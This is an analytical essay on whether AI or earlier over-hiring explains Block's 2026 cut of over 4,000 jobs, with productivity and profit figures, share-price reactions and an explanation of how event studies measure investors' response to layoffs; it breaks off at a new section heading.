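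*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) comes closer to explaining which companies gain. It covers DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models that anyone can download. After Kimi K3 appeared, listed Chinese companies that do little except build AI models fell much further than contracts tied to the future share prices of Anthropic and OpenAI, which lost 1.8 and 5.0 percent. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft had no comparably large falls, although all three own stakes in AI developers. The paper concludes that the most important factors are a company's place in the chain of production and whether it owns complementary assets, such as customer relationships and distribution, that remain valuable when AI becomes cheap. Two releases are thin evidence for a general rule, but the rule is useful to test on Block.

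### Why Block counted as a winner

Block also sells software, so investors could have treated its news as a warning about Block itself. Why they didn't can only be inferred, because share prices don't show investors' reasons.

One likely reason is that much of Block's income depends on payments and loans. A customer that lays off staff would pay less to a vendor that charges per seat, but not necessarily to Block. Block also has complementary assets in its millions of Square sellers and Cash App users. A café owner might get an AI agent to write a till program in an afternoon, but would still need someone to process card payments, deal with fraud and perhaps provide a loan.

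Block also raised its forecast the same evening, while investors in most other software companies had a threat to consider and no estimate of savings to weigh against it. Dell made no comparable announcement about replacing staff with AI, but its shares rose 21.8 percent on 27 February after it reported results, so a technology company with good news could still make a large gain that day.

Block's slide from late January to 12 February overlapped with a loss of about $1 trillion in the S&P software index, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026). Investors seem to have sold Block along with the rest of the sector. If so, part of the jump in Block's shares on 27 February came from investors who had expected AI to hurt the company and changed their minds.

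Investors may have been too quick to assume that Block would benefit. If AI lets 6,000 people run Block, it would also let a new competitor build a payments service with a small staff, and Block would then have to give up some of its savings by lowering its fees. The Citrini scenario is also bad for payment companies, because in it AI agents look for ways around card fees. And if most employers follow Dorsey's example, many of the people who lose their jobs will be Cash App borrowers and customers of the shops that use Square.

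## Whether AI explains Block's cuts

Dorsey said Block could cut so many jobs because AI let each employee do more work. His critics thought Block had hired too many people during the pandemic and was correcting the mistake. On either view, a smaller Block could keep selling as much as before, so good results after the cuts don't show who was right.

The AI and over-hiring explanations differ mostly about what happened before February 2026. If AI caused the cuts, output per employee should have risen once staff had the tools, and the cuts should have been deepest in jobs where AI does most of the tasks. If over-hiring caused them, Block should have had too many people before useful AI tools existed, and the cuts should have fallen on duplicated teams, surplus managers and projects that earned little.

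Both could be partly true. Dorsey may also have cut jobs because of what he expected AI to do later. In his letter to employees, he wrote less about jobs that AI had already replaced than about what was coming, according to a Bloomberg report published in The Star as *Jack Dorsey’s 4,000 job cuts at Block arouse suspicions of AI-washing*. If he was acting on that expectation, he may have been sincere about AI even though the gains had not yet arrived.

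### Hiring and earlier layoffs

Block's workforce more than tripled from 3,835 at the end of 2019 to about 12,430 at the end of 2022, partly through acquisitions such as that of the lender Afterpay in 2022. By late 2023 it had reached 13,000, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. Around that time Dorsey, Block's chief executive, told staff that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue", as Fortune (2024) reported. So he thought Block was overstaffed before it started developing its main AI tool in early 2024.

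Dorsey then capped the number of employees and began cutting jobs. Block laid off about 1,000 people in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025, according to *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce* (2026) from The Block, a news site unrelated to the company. By the end of 2025, Block had 10,205 employees, more than a fifth below the peak. DL News' *Jack Dorsey’s Block slashes 40% of staff in major AI-driven restructuring* reported that Block had not given AI as the reason for any layoffs before February 2026.

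Another round of cuts began weeks before the main announcement. On 7 February, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported in *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* that up to 10 percent of employees might lose their jobs in annual performance reviews. According to Gizmodo's *The Curious Case of the Block ‘AI Layoffs’*, Dorsey said that a sizable portion of the staff had been "phoning it in". The article pointed out that he already had the AI tools he would credit later that month.

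The two February rounds of layoffs may overlap. WIRED's *Inside the Rolling Layoffs at Jack Dorsey's Block* reported that hundreds of people had been laid off early in the month, but on 26 February Dorsey still put the workforce at over 10,000, barely below December's count. He may have used an old figure. If those people were still on the payroll, however, Block blamed performance and then AI for some of the same job losses.

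Zachary Gunn, an analyst at the investment bank Financial Technology Partners, told Bloomberg that the layoffs were "more about the business being bloated for so long" than about AI. He based this on Block's total headcount. Bloomberg added that Block had been slower than its peers to cut back after the pandemic. The weak share price gave Dorsey a reason to cut costs, and perhaps to present the cuts favorably, but it doesn't show how many employees Block needed.

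Over-hiring alone does not easily explain the size of the cut from 13,000 people to 6,000. It would mean that more than half of the late-2023 workforce was unnecessary, even though the business has grown since then. This is possible. Elon Musk cut 80 percent of the staff at Twitter, Dorsey's other company, after buying it in 2022, and the service stayed online without help from today's coding agents. Employees at an overstaffed company may also be busy, but with projects that cost more than they earn.

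### What Block said about AI

Block's main internal tool is Goose, an AI agent that uses large language models to write code, draft emails and automate routine tasks. Ahuja said in *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026) that the company had used Goose for about 18 months, so since roughly September 2024. Her main figure, from Block's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Call*, was a rise of more than 40 percent in code shipped per engineer since September 2025. She also told Estrada that a model for judging lending risk, which once took a full quarter to build, now took a fraction of that time.

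Even if that figure applied to every employee, not just engineers, it would account for only about 2,900 of the roughly 4,200 jobs Block cut. For 6,000 people to do the work of 10,205, each would have to do 70 percent more. The other 1,300 or so cuts need another explanation, such as surplus staff, abandoned projects or gains that Block expected but did not yet have.

The amount of code is also a poor measure of useful work, since AI tools can produce a lot of code that adds little. The average per engineer can also rise because the least productive engineers leave. If a tenth of all engineers had been shipping no code and had left in early February, the average would have risen 11 percent even without AI. That is too small to explain a 40 percent rise, so the tools probably made engineers faster.

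Dorsey said the decisive change came in December 2025. He told WIRED, as quoted by Gizmodo, that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3 had become good at working on large existing programs, whereas earlier models were mainly good at starting new ones. This matters for Block, whose engineers mostly change software that is already running. But both versions came out in early February 2026, so he either had early access or mixed up the version numbers.

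*Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that Block's leaders tried out the new models over the holidays. They then worked out the "minimal number of people" they needed to keep the service running, satisfy regulators, and meet the company's promises to investors while rebuilding it around AI. Dorsey said they went from considering the cuts to carrying them out in about three weeks. Ahuja described "a two-year journey" and said leaders across the company built their plans from similar principles, without a percentage target from the top. The accounts are compatible if she meant the years spent on the tools and he meant the time spent deciding how many people to keep.

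But this exercise would have led to layoffs at any overstaffed company, with or without AI. It estimates how many more people a company has than it needs, not how much of that excess is due to AI. To find that out, Block's leaders would have had to answer the same questions twice, once assuming the new tools and once assuming the tools of 2023. Neither Dorsey nor Ahuja has described doing that.

Block published stronger figures in its May letter to shareholders. Production code changes per engineer rose more than 2.5-fold between January and mid-April. If Block cut engineers in the same proportion as other staff, total changes still rose by nearly half, so the smaller number of engineers can't alone explain the increase. An internal tool called Builderbot was making 15 percent of the changes, with a person deciding only whether to release them.

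The rate of incidents following code changes also fell by more than 40 percent from the previous quarter to the first quarter, which Block credited to a broader focus on reliability as well as AI. Both figures share a weakness because they count changes. If an AI tool splits one large change into five small ones, the number of changes rises and incidents per change will probably fall, even though the engineers have built nothing more. The May figures are still the best evidence for Dorsey's claim, but they mostly describe what happened after he made his decision.

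### Dorsey's replies to the charge of AI-washing

AI-washing means attributing layoffs to AI when the claim is false or exaggerated. The Decoder, an AI news site, wrote that Dorsey was at least partly doing this. Malik (2026), a technology writer and investor, argued that "AI-native" was just the latest name for what Amazon called "right-sizing" and Meta called the "Year of Efficiency".

Dorsey answered on X the day after the announcement. He admitted that Block had over-hired during the pandemic and blamed himself for giving Square and Cash App separate company structures, which he said Block had corrected in mid-2024. He wrote that blaming the layoffs on over-hiring alone "misses all the complexity", because Block had also expanded into lending, banking and instalment payments.

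New lines of business are a good reason to hire, but they don't explain why Block needed so many fewer people in 2026, when it was still in all of those businesses. It also seems unlikely that the correction was complete in 2024. Merging two management structures may have ended the duplication on paper, but Block laid off another 931 people in March 2025 and was planning more cuts in early February 2026.

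When WIRED asked Dorsey whether the layoffs were AI-washing, he called them "proactive" and said the tools were "presenting a future" in which companies would have a different structure. He seems to be betting on later gains more than reporting gains already made. Kristina McElheran, a management professor at the University of Toronto Scarborough, gave Bloomberg a possible reason for making such a bet all at once, which is that a large, irreversible step can convince employees and customers that a company really is changing direction. On this view, the cut is partly a way to force the company to use AI, and any productivity gain would come afterwards.

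Dorsey's other explanations support different conclusions. In the February call he promised "extreme focus" on four things, which suggests that some jobs disappeared because Block was dropping projects. In December 2026, Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reported him saying that the chain of command had been slowing down information and that he wanted fewer managers. He and Roelof Botha, a Block board member, had earlier made a related argument, writing that AI was prompting a move away from the traditional management hierarchy. AI may well help a company pass information around without managers. But overgrown companies were removing layers of management long before AI, so this explanation is consistent both with cuts made because of AI and with cuts made because Block had grown too large.

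### Gross profit per employee

"I don't think this is about bloat," Ahuja said in response to people who suspected over-hiring, and she pointed to Block's gross profit per employee. She told Estrada that it was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed roughly the same while the workforce grew to around 13,000. It then rose to about $750,000 in 2024, and Block was aiming for $2 million in 2026.

Gross profit per employee rises whenever a company cuts staff and its gross profit holds up, whatever the reason for the cuts. Suppose a company with 100 employees makes $100 million of gross profit, or $1 million per employee. If it lays off 30 people and gross profit stays the same, the figure rises to $1.43 million. The increase is the same whether those 30 people were contributing nothing, an AI tool let the other 70 do all the work, or the company needed all 30 but losing them didn't hurt sales for a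 year.

Block's figures show how much of the expected doubling comes from the layoffs. The last row of the table assumes that Block meets its February forecast without laying anyone off.

| | Gross profit | Employees | Gross profit per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10.36 billion | 10,205 | $1.02 million |
| 2026 forecast, with the cuts | $12.20 billion | 6,000 | $2.03 million |
| 2026 forecast, without the cuts | $12.20 billion | 10,205 | $1.20 million |

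More than four-fifths of the increase comes from dividing by fewer employees. The calculation also divides Block's January and February earnings by 6,000, although more than 10,000 people still worked there in those months. Ahuja could reply that only AI made it possible to run the company with 6,000 people. That may be true, but it is the claim in dispute, and the $2 million figure isn't evidence for it.

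The increases before 2026 deserve more attention because they came before the big layoffs. By Ahuja's rounded figures, gross profit per employee rose by about half in 2024 and by about a third in 2025. Goose was in use for only the last few months of 2024, so it can't have caused much of that year's increase. That year's layoffs, hiring cap and business growth are more likely causes. AI had more time to help in 2025, but Block's workforce was also still shrinking.

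Lending also raised the figure, because gross profit doesn't subtract loan losses and extra loans take little staff time. The category that includes Block's consumer loans supplied $384 million, or 68 percent, of the $561 million growth in quarterly gross profit between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Subtracting losses on loans and payments reduces that growth from 24 percent to 14 percent. A company that lends more to the same customers will look more productive on Ahuja's measure even if it doesn't use AI.

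Her point about the flat years is also open to two readings. If Block had been hiring people it didn't need, gross profit per employee should have fallen, and she said it didn't. But a payments company should become more efficient as it grows, because the same software can handle many more payments. Block more than tripled its staff with almost no gain in gross profit per employee, which is roughly what a critic would expect if it had hired too freely. Dorsey seemed to reject the measure as a reason for the cuts, telling WIRED that Block had not been trying to fix its revenue per employee, since it was "already ahead of all of our peers".

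### Accounts from employees

Aaron Zamost, Block's head of communications, policy and people until 2020, drew on conversations with former colleagues in *I Worked for Block. Its A.I. Job Cuts Aren’t What They Seem* (2026). He wrote that the layoffs looked like ordinary cost management, and that Block had shrunk its policy team and eliminated diversity and inclusion roles. Coding agents don't do those jobs, which counts against AI as the explanation for those cuts. But they may be a small part of the more than 4,000 job cuts, and Zamost had left almost six years earlier.

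Other former employees told the Guardian that Dorsey was overstating what the tools could do, according to LeadDev's *The latest tech layoffs have all the hallmarks of AI washing* (2026). They had used the tools, but they had also just lost their jobs and were unlikely to be neutral. Fortune (2026) reported on a woman who had joined Block to build AI and lost her job within weeks. Her case suggests that the company was not simply swapping other staff for AI specialists.

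Naoko Takeda, a data scientist, was not laid off but quit anyway. She wrote on LinkedIn that Block had offered her a 75 percent raise to stay. Gizmodo inferred that Block might not save much on wages if other people received similar offers. Her offer can't have been typical, because giving the 6,000 remaining employees a 75 percent raise would cost as much as 4,500 average salaries. That is more than the roughly 4,200 salaries Block stopped paying, and Block was forecasting lower costs. The offer does suggest that Block was afraid of losing certain people and that AI could not easily do their work.

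Within weeks Block rehired at least four of the people it had laid off. One said that Block's leaders had called the layoff "a clerical error", according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). A technical lead got some teammates back after arguing that the cuts had left critical work understaffed, according to Particle.news' *Block Rehires At Least Four Workers After 4,000 Layoffs*. Dorsey later said on a podcast that the company had made some mistakes and had kept some spare staff in case it did. Four people are about 0.1 percent of those laid off, and any company that chose 4,000 names in a few weeks would probably make a few mistakes.

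### Evidence that could separate the explanations

A list of the jobs cut, by role and team, would help most in judging whether AI explains the cuts, but Block has not published one. Deep cuts among engineers and customer support staff would fit the AI explanation, since AI tools can do much of that work. Over-hiring would be a better explanation if the deep cuts were among managers, recruiters and people on abandoned projects. A further round of layoffs in November 2026 affected customer and risk operations. The internal notice described by Baller Alert included the phrase "better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not refer to AI by name.

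Block could provide even more convincing evidence by comparing the output of teams that adopted Goose early with that of similar teams that adopted it late. If the early teams were already getting more done per person before February and didn't slow down after losing people, while the late teams struggled after similar cuts, that would be good evidence that AI explains the cuts. If both kinds of team managed equally well, Block probably had too many people to begin with. The company should be able to make this comparison, because it told shareholders in May that its decisions, code and progress are "recorded and machine readable".

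Block's later hiring can only partly show whether AI explains the cuts. If Block rehired hundreds of people, or paid contractors to do the same jobs, it would suggest that Dorsey had cut for gains that AI had not yet delivered. Rehiring almost nobody would be consistent with both AI and over-hiring, because Block would need few of its former employees back whether AI does their work or nobody needs to do it.

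Other companies may provide the best test of whether AI explains the cuts. Goose is open source, and anyone can pay to use the Anthropic and OpenAI models that impressed Dorsey. Some payment and software companies have those tools but did not triple their staff during the pandemic. If several of them cut 40 percent of their employees and keep growing, over-hiring can't be the reason they were able to. If only companies that hired as freely as Block can make such cuts without harm, AI was probably the smaller part of the explanation.

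## Block's results and share price since February

Block raised its 2026 forecast three times between May and November. In early November its shares traded at about $84, 54 percent above their price just before Dorsey announced the layoffs. The layoffs account for only part of the higher profit that supported that price, because Block was also lending much more and American consumers kept spending.

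### Three higher forecasts

| Forecast for 2026, by month of publication | Gross profit | Adjusted operating income | Adjusted earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $12.20 billion | $3.20 billion | $3.66 |
| May | $12.33 billion | $3.34 billion | $3.84 |
| August | $12.51 billion | $3.47 billion | $4.02 |
| November | $12.63 billion | $3.52 billion | $4.15 |

On 7 May, Block reported first-quarter gross profit of $2.91 billion, up 27 percent from a year earlier, and adjusted operating income of $728 million. Both were above its forecasts. It raised its February forecasts for 2026 growth from 18 to 19 percent for gross profit and from 54 to 62 percent for adjusted earnings per share.

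The second quarter was better still. Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports gross profit of $3.17 billion, up 25 percent, and adjusted operating income of $864 million. Adjusted earnings of $1.02 a share beat analysts' expectations by almost 17 percent, according to Google Finance.

In the third quarter, gross profit rose 22 percent to $3.24 billion, above Block's forecast of $3.13 billion. Adjusted operating income nearly doubled, from $480 million to $923 million, above the forecast of $875 million. Block then raised its full-year forecasts by nearly the same amounts as it had beaten the quarterly ones, so it expected about as much from the fourth quarter as it had in August. The bigger news was Block's first forecast for 2027, which *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) reported as gross profit of $14.52 billion,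 an increase of 15 percent.

Between February and November, the forecast for gross profit rose by $0.43 billion and the forecast for adjusted operating income rose by $0.32 billion, or about 75 cents for each extra dollar of gross profit. Before the layoffs, Block had been turning 20 to 37 cents of each extra dollar of gross profit into operating income. Its costs are therefore probably even lower than the reduced level it planned in February.

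### How much the layoffs added to profit

Block expects the February layoffs to save $800 million to $900 million a year, Baller Alert reported, less than the $1 billion Morgan Stanley had estimated. By the end of September, Block had recorded $495 million in charges for the layoffs, near the top of its estimate. About seven months of savings at the full rate would cover those charges.

The expected saving works out to between $200 million and $225 million a quarter. The table uses this range to break down the rise in adjusted operating income from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026.

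| | Effect on adjusted operating income |
|---|---|
| Higher gross profit | +$578 million |
| Higher losses on loans and payments | −$238 million |
| Savings from the layoffs | +$200 million to +$225 million |
| Higher spending on everything else | −$97 million to −$122 million |
| Total change | +$443 million |

The figure for other spending is the amount needed to make the items add up to the total, so it also includes any error in Block's estimate of the savings. If that estimate is accurate, the savings equal about half of the increase in adjusted operating income. If Block had kept everyone and sold just as much, its adjusted operating income would still have grown by roughly half.

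24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) instead attributed almost the whole increase to Cash App's lending, which looks like an overstatement. Cash App's gross profit rose by about $446 million. Even if all of that came from loans, the higher losses would offset more than half of it, assuming they came mostly from the same loans.

Lending still matters a great deal to these results. Losses on loans and payments rose 65.6 percent in a year, to $601.7 million. Subtracting them from gross profit in both years reduces the third quarter's growth from 22 percent to about 15 percent. Ahuja, the finance chief, told Shaju and Srivastava that customers were repaying their loans at strong rates. But the US economy grew that quarter at its fastest pace in a year, so those rates are weak evidence of how the loans would perform in a recession.

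Block's spending on product development, where savings on engineers should appear, fell 11 percent to $636 million, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). The Taiwanese news report presented the drop as a sign that AI was making up for the missing staff. But the drop is small for a company that cut over 40 percent of its workforce. Block may have cut fewer engineers than other staff, or spent part of the savings on raises and AI tools.

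Block's earnings are much lower under standard accounting. Its adjusted earnings for the first three quarters total $3.00 a share, but its standard earnings total only 55 cents, from a loss of 52 cents followed by profits of 15 cents and 92 cents. The third-quarter profit benefited from a $230 million gain on the bitcoin Block owns, as 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026) reported.

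The layoffs account for well under half of the gap between Block's adjusted and standard operating income, which was $1.32 billion in the first half of the year alone. Legal costs explain some of the rest. In the third quarter Block excluded another $435 million of charges, most of them for legal matters, according to 24/7 Wall St. In November it agreed to pay about $442.5 million to settle a lawsuit by people who had bought its shares between February 2020 and August 2024, as secwatch.observer's *Block agrees to pay $442.5M to settle federal securities class action* (2026) reported. The settlement, which a court still has to approve, would cost shareholders nearly as much as the layoffs did, though it has no bearing on whether the layoffs worked.

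### How the shares responded

The August results did not initially lift Block's shares. On 6 August, the first trading day after Block published them, its German listing was down 5.4 percent in the late afternoon, according to Google Finance. Fewer than 4,000 shares had changed hands there, so the exact percentage means little. Earlier that day, the listing had reached its highest price in a year, and investors may already have expected a good quarter. Block's forecast of slower growth may also have contributed to the fall. It expected gross profit to rise 18 percent in the third quarter, after 25 percent in the second, and its annual forecast implied only about 15 percent in the fourth.

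Block's shares rose 15.3 percent to $87.63 on 4 November after its third-quarter results, according to SmartArena's *Block: výsledky za 3. štvrťrok 2026*, a Slovak-language market report prepared with AI. The S&P 500 rose 1.6 percent that day, so Block's abnormal return was 13.7 percentage points, compared with 17.2 points on 27 February.

The after-hours gain on 3 November was smaller than the next day's gain, the reverse of February, when the evening gain was much larger. The shares were up about 6 percent that evening when *Block-Aktie +6%* (2026) gave a price of $80.20, and about 8 percent at their highest.

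The change in the 2026 earnings forecast also explains less of the November jump than of the February one. In February the forecast rose 14.4 percent and the shares rose 16.8 percent. In November the forecast rose only 3.2 percent and the shares rose 15.3 percent. Investors were probably responding to the forecast for 2027, in which adjusted operating income grows by 30 percent. Some of that growth should require no new effort, because 2027 will be the first year with the full savings from the layoffs in every quarter.

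InTickers' *Block, Inc. (XYZ) Stock Analysis* gives a price of $84.04 around 6 November. The table's 3 November price is calculated from the next day's gain, and each multiple uses Block's then-current 2026 forecast.

| Date | Share price | Change since 26 February | Multiple of forecast 2026 earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | $54.53 | | 17.0 |
| 27 February | $63.70 | +17% | 17.4 |
| 3 November | $76.00 | +39% | 18.9 |
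| 4 November | $87.63 | +61% | 21.1 |
| About 6 November | $84.04 | +54% | 20.3 |

The February gain had therefore lasted more than eight months. The shares would have to fall 24 percent from $84.04 to return to their 27 February close, and 35 percent to erase the February gain.

The multiple is higher partly because by November investors care more about next year's earnings than this year's. If earnings per share grow by the same 30 percent as adjusted operating income, they will reach about $5.40 in 2027, and $84.04 is about 16 times that. In February Morgan Stanley's analyst had expected $5.19 for 2027, and the closing price was 12.3 times his estimate. So investors in November were paying much more for 2027 earnings only slightly higher than one optimistic analyst had predicted. This may be partly because three quarters of better results had made those earnings easier to believe.

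Some of the 54 percent may have come from a rising market. Given Block's beta of 2.55, a 21 percent rise in the S&P 500 over the same period would account for all of it, and a 10 percent rise for about half. Technology shares fell in the autumn, so Block's gain looks better beside theirs. A fair comparison would also subtract the returns of payment and software companies over the same months. Investors had sold Block along with other software companies before the announcement, so if the sector recovered, that recovery explains part of Block's later gain.

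### Running Block with fewer people

By November, the forecast for gross profit was 3.5 percent higher than in February, despite the risk that the cuts would reduce gross profit by delaying products or making payments unreliable.

Block's figures on reliability are encouraging but incomplete. In May it reported that the rate of incidents after a code change had fallen by more than 70 percent in a year and had kept improving in the two months after the layoffs. The number of changes was also rising, so the total number of incidents fell by less than the rate did. For example, if Block made nearly 50 percent more changes and the rate fell by 40 percent, the total would fall by only about 11 percent. An incident rate also doesn't measure how long each failure lasted or how many customers it affected.

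Serious and repeated service failures would probably have reduced customers' use of Block's products, because a café that can't take card payments loses sales and may switch to another provider. In the second quarter, the value of payments through Square in the United States grew 10 percent, the fastest rate in three years, and Block listed customer retention among the reasons. Cash App had 60 million monthly users in September, a million more than in June. However, sellers who have bought Square's hardware may be slow to leave, so these figures may not show the effect of failures right away.

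Block also kept launching products. In the second quarter it introduced a $40-a-month phone plan, small tap-to-pay tags linked to the Cash App Card, and digital dollars in Cash App. Its teams had presumably started on some of these before the layoffs, so products released in 2027 will be a better guide to what the smaller workforce can build.

Block rehired at least four of the people it had laid off. It also expanded its field sales team in the United States and abroad in the first quarter, because it was earning good returns on those salespeople.

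On 4 November, the day its shares rose 15.3 percent, Block told some employees that it was eliminating their jobs. The cuts affected customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content, according to a message that Business Insider reviewed and Baller Alert described. Block declined to comment, and the number of people affected is unknown. US staff who signed a separation agreement got three months of health coverage, compared with six in February.

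In February Dorsey had defended one large cut by saying that repeated rounds were "destructive to morale, to focus, and to the trust" of customers and shareholders. A small later round in a few departments weakens the argument for treating severance as a one-time cost. It does not undo the savings from the first round, and it may even mean that Block had found more work it could automate, since customer support is among the jobs AI tools handle best.

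### Block's later statements about AI

Block has described AI as doing more of its work with each letter to shareholders. It said that all of its employees were using AI tools in early April, and that the tools reviewed more than 90 percent of proposed code changes in the first half of that month. By June, it said, AI agents "helped write and review nearly all" of the changes that went into use. The June figure is not comparable to the 15 percent of changes that Builderbot was making almost alone in April, because it could include changes that an engineer wrote with some help and a quick check from an agent.

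In August Dorsey similarly told analysts and investors that Block was developing and shipping products faster despite the cuts, and that other businesses could copy the approach, as Adams (2026) reported in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*, reported that Ahuja spoke in October of "a new frontier as to what the organization looks like", with AI agents starting to appear on organisation charts.

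Block's results since February make it more believable that about 6,000 people can run the company and keep it growing, but they do not establish whether AI is the reason. They are also weak evidence of whether the February share price was sensible at the time, since no one could have known then how strong consumer spending would be in the autumn.

Block has launched Builderlab, a service that sells other companies the kind of AI tools it developed for its own staff. Its chief operating officer, Owen Jennings, said he expected the first revenue directly from AI tools in the fourth quarter. Selling the tools gives Block another reason to talk up what they did for it. But outside customers can compare them with rival products, and if many of those customers pay for Builderlab and renew, that would be better evidence that the tools save work than anything Block has published about its own engineers.

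## How investors have received other layoffs

Most layoff announcements barely move a company's share price, and the average effect is slightly negative. *The Changing Relationship Between Job Loss Announcements and Stock Prices* (Farber and Hallock, 2008) found that shares lost an average of 0.3 percent over three days across 4,273 announcements by large US companies between 1970 and 1999. There is less evidence on layoffs that companies attribute to AI or automation, and it puts the average between zero and a fall of about 2 percent. Block's abnormal return of 17 percentage points was far above these averages, but its announcement was also unusual, because Block cut a far larger share of its staff than most companies do and raised its profit forecast the same evening.

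### How an event study works

An event study averages many announcements so that unrelated news, which helps some of the companies and hurts others, mostly cancels out.

Researchers first choose announcements by a rule that doesn't depend on what the shares did next, because a list drawn from memorable headlines would contain too many big jumps and falls. Farber and Hallock used every layoff they could find in the Wall Street Journal at any company that had been in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, at some point in those 30 years.

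They then estimate how each share normally moves. Farber and Hallock fitted a straight line relating the share's daily return to the market's, using data from 60 to 30 trading days before each announcement. The line's slope is the share's beta (β), and its intercept is alpha (α), the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move. Stopping 30 trading days before the announcement keeps the effect of most rumours about the layoff out of the estimate.

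If R is the share's return on a given day and M is the market's, the abnormal return that day is

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M).

The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over a few days around the announcement. Farber and Hallock used three days, from the day before the newspaper report to the day after. The table shows the calculation for a made-up company with an alpha of zero and a beta of 1.2.

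| | Market | Share | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | +0.5% | +1.0% | +0.6% | +0.4 |
| Day of the report | −1.0% | −3.0% | −1.2% | −1.8 |
| Day after | 0.0% | +0.3% | 0.0% | +0.3 |
| Three days | | | | −1.1 |

The share price fell about 1.7 percent over the three days. The market's fall accounts for part of that, leaving 1.1 percentage points attributable to the layoff.

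The last step is to average the results for all N companies and check whether chance could have produced the average. If s is the standard deviation of the individual results, a measure of how widely they are spread, then

t = average ÷ (s ÷ √N).

The part in brackets is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the average. Researchers usually take a t above 2 or below −2 as evidence of a real effect. For Farber and Hallock's full sample, the average is −0.315 percent and the standard error is 0.073, so t is −4.3. The effect is real but tiny, and detecting it took thousands of announcements. With 100 announcements and the same spread, the standard error would have been almost half a percentage point, and researchers could not have distinguished the effect from zero.

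Even across many layoffs, the method measures only what was new to investors, so it understates the effect of a layoff they already expected. monday.com, an Israeli company that makes work-management software, cut more than 600 jobs in July 2026 and cited AI. שחף (2026), in *המשקיעים דורשים את ליטרת הבשר שלהם*, described investors as demanding their pound of flesh. When investors have been pressing for cuts, the share price may already reflect part of the gain before the company announces them.

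Layoffs can also coincide repeatedly with other news, and averaging across many layoffs won't remove the effect of that news. For example, Block's shares jumped on 4 November 2026 after strong results. A later round of layoffs came the same day, and a careless researcher would attribute the jump to them.

Timing is a further problem for studies of AI layoffs in particular. The standard error formula assumes that each announcement is independent evidence. If ten software companies announce layoffs in the same bad week for software shares, their results are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, and the calculated t-statistic will look more convincing than it should.

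### Layoffs before AI

A layoff means the company will spend less on wages, which is good for profit, but it may also mean the company is selling less than investors thought. Farber and Hallock call cuts that follow from weak sales "deficient demand" layoffs and those that follow from better ways of working "efficiency" layoffs. Dorsey was describing an efficiency layoff, which ought to raise a share price.

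A small layoff should raise a company's share price if investors learn nothing bad from it. Suppose a company has $100 million of revenue and $90 million of costs, including $30 million of wages. Cutting 1.6 percent of its workforce, the typical cut in Farber and Hallock's data, would save about $0.5 million a year and raise its profit from $10 million to $10.5 million. If the saving came as a surprise and lasted, the shares should gain close to 5 percent, less a little for severance.

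Earlier studies found that share prices fell slightly, on average, when companies announced layoffs. Farber and Hallock collected eleven estimates from these studies, most of them covering the 1980s and early 1990s. The estimates ranged from −0.2 to −1.3 percent, with a median of −0.5 percent. All were negative, even though the samples ranged from 38 to 1,287 announcements and some studies looked only at plant closings or at Canadian companies. Investors must usually have expected the cost savings already or learned something discouraging along with them.

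The average reaction became milder over time. It was −0.59 percent in the 1970s, −0.24 percent in the 1980s and −0.06 percent in the 1990s, when it was indistinguishable from zero. The obvious explanation is that efficiency layoffs, which investors liked better, became more common, as the table shows. The table omits announcements for which the newspaper gave another reason or none.

| Reason given | Share of layoffs, 1970s | Average return, 1970s | Share of layoffs, 1990s | Average return, 1990s |
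|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak demand | 47% | −0.86% | 31% | −0.41% |
| Reorganisation | 9% | −0.11% | 24% | +0.20% |
| Costs | 14% | −0.87% | 22% | +0.29% |
| Plant closing | 8% | −0.04% | 8% | −1.50% |

But the change in reasons explains very little of the rise. Farber and Hallock calculated that if the mix of reasons had shifted as it did but investors' response to each reason had stayed the same, the average reaction would have risen by only 0.07 or 0.08 of a percentage point, about 15 percent of the actual rise of 0.53. The rest came from investors responding more favorably to the same stated reason. When a company said it was cutting jobs to save money, its shares fell by nearly 1 percent in the 1970s but rose slightly in the 1990s.

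The reason for the change is unknown. Farber and Hallock also checked whether the industries, the kinds of worker or the size of the cuts had shifted, and none of these explained it. The average reaction to layoffs attributed to reorganisation rose. It would have fallen if companies had learned to describe weak demand as reorganisation, because that would have added bad news to the category.

The efficiency layoffs of the 1990s were still followed by gains of only 0.2 or 0.3 percent, which is too small to notice in a single share, whose price often moves more than that in an hour. The stated reason is also a poor guide to how investors will react to any one announcement. The reason, the decade, the industry, the size of the cut and everything else Farber and Hallock recorded together explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in returns.

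Part of the problem may be that the stated reasons for layoffs are inaccurate. Farber and Hallock raise this possibility for the car industry, where oil shocks cut demand in the 1970s and companies reorganised in the 1980s. Investors' reaction to layoffs improved sharply between those decades, as one would expect, but the reasons reported in the newspaper didn't explain the improvement.

Farber and Hallock also separated layoffs announced within ten days of an earnings report from the rest. Those near earnings reports had an average return of −0.02 percent, compared with −0.48 percent for the others. Companies may prefer to announce cuts alongside good results, or the reaction to the results may obscure the reaction to the layoff. Farber and Hallock reasonably put more trust in the isolated announcements. Block's announcement belongs in the group near earnings reports, where the average return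 is a less reliable measure of how investors react to layoffs. However, the difference of about half a percentage point between the groups is tiny compared with Block's 17 percent rise.

### When companies gave automation as the reason

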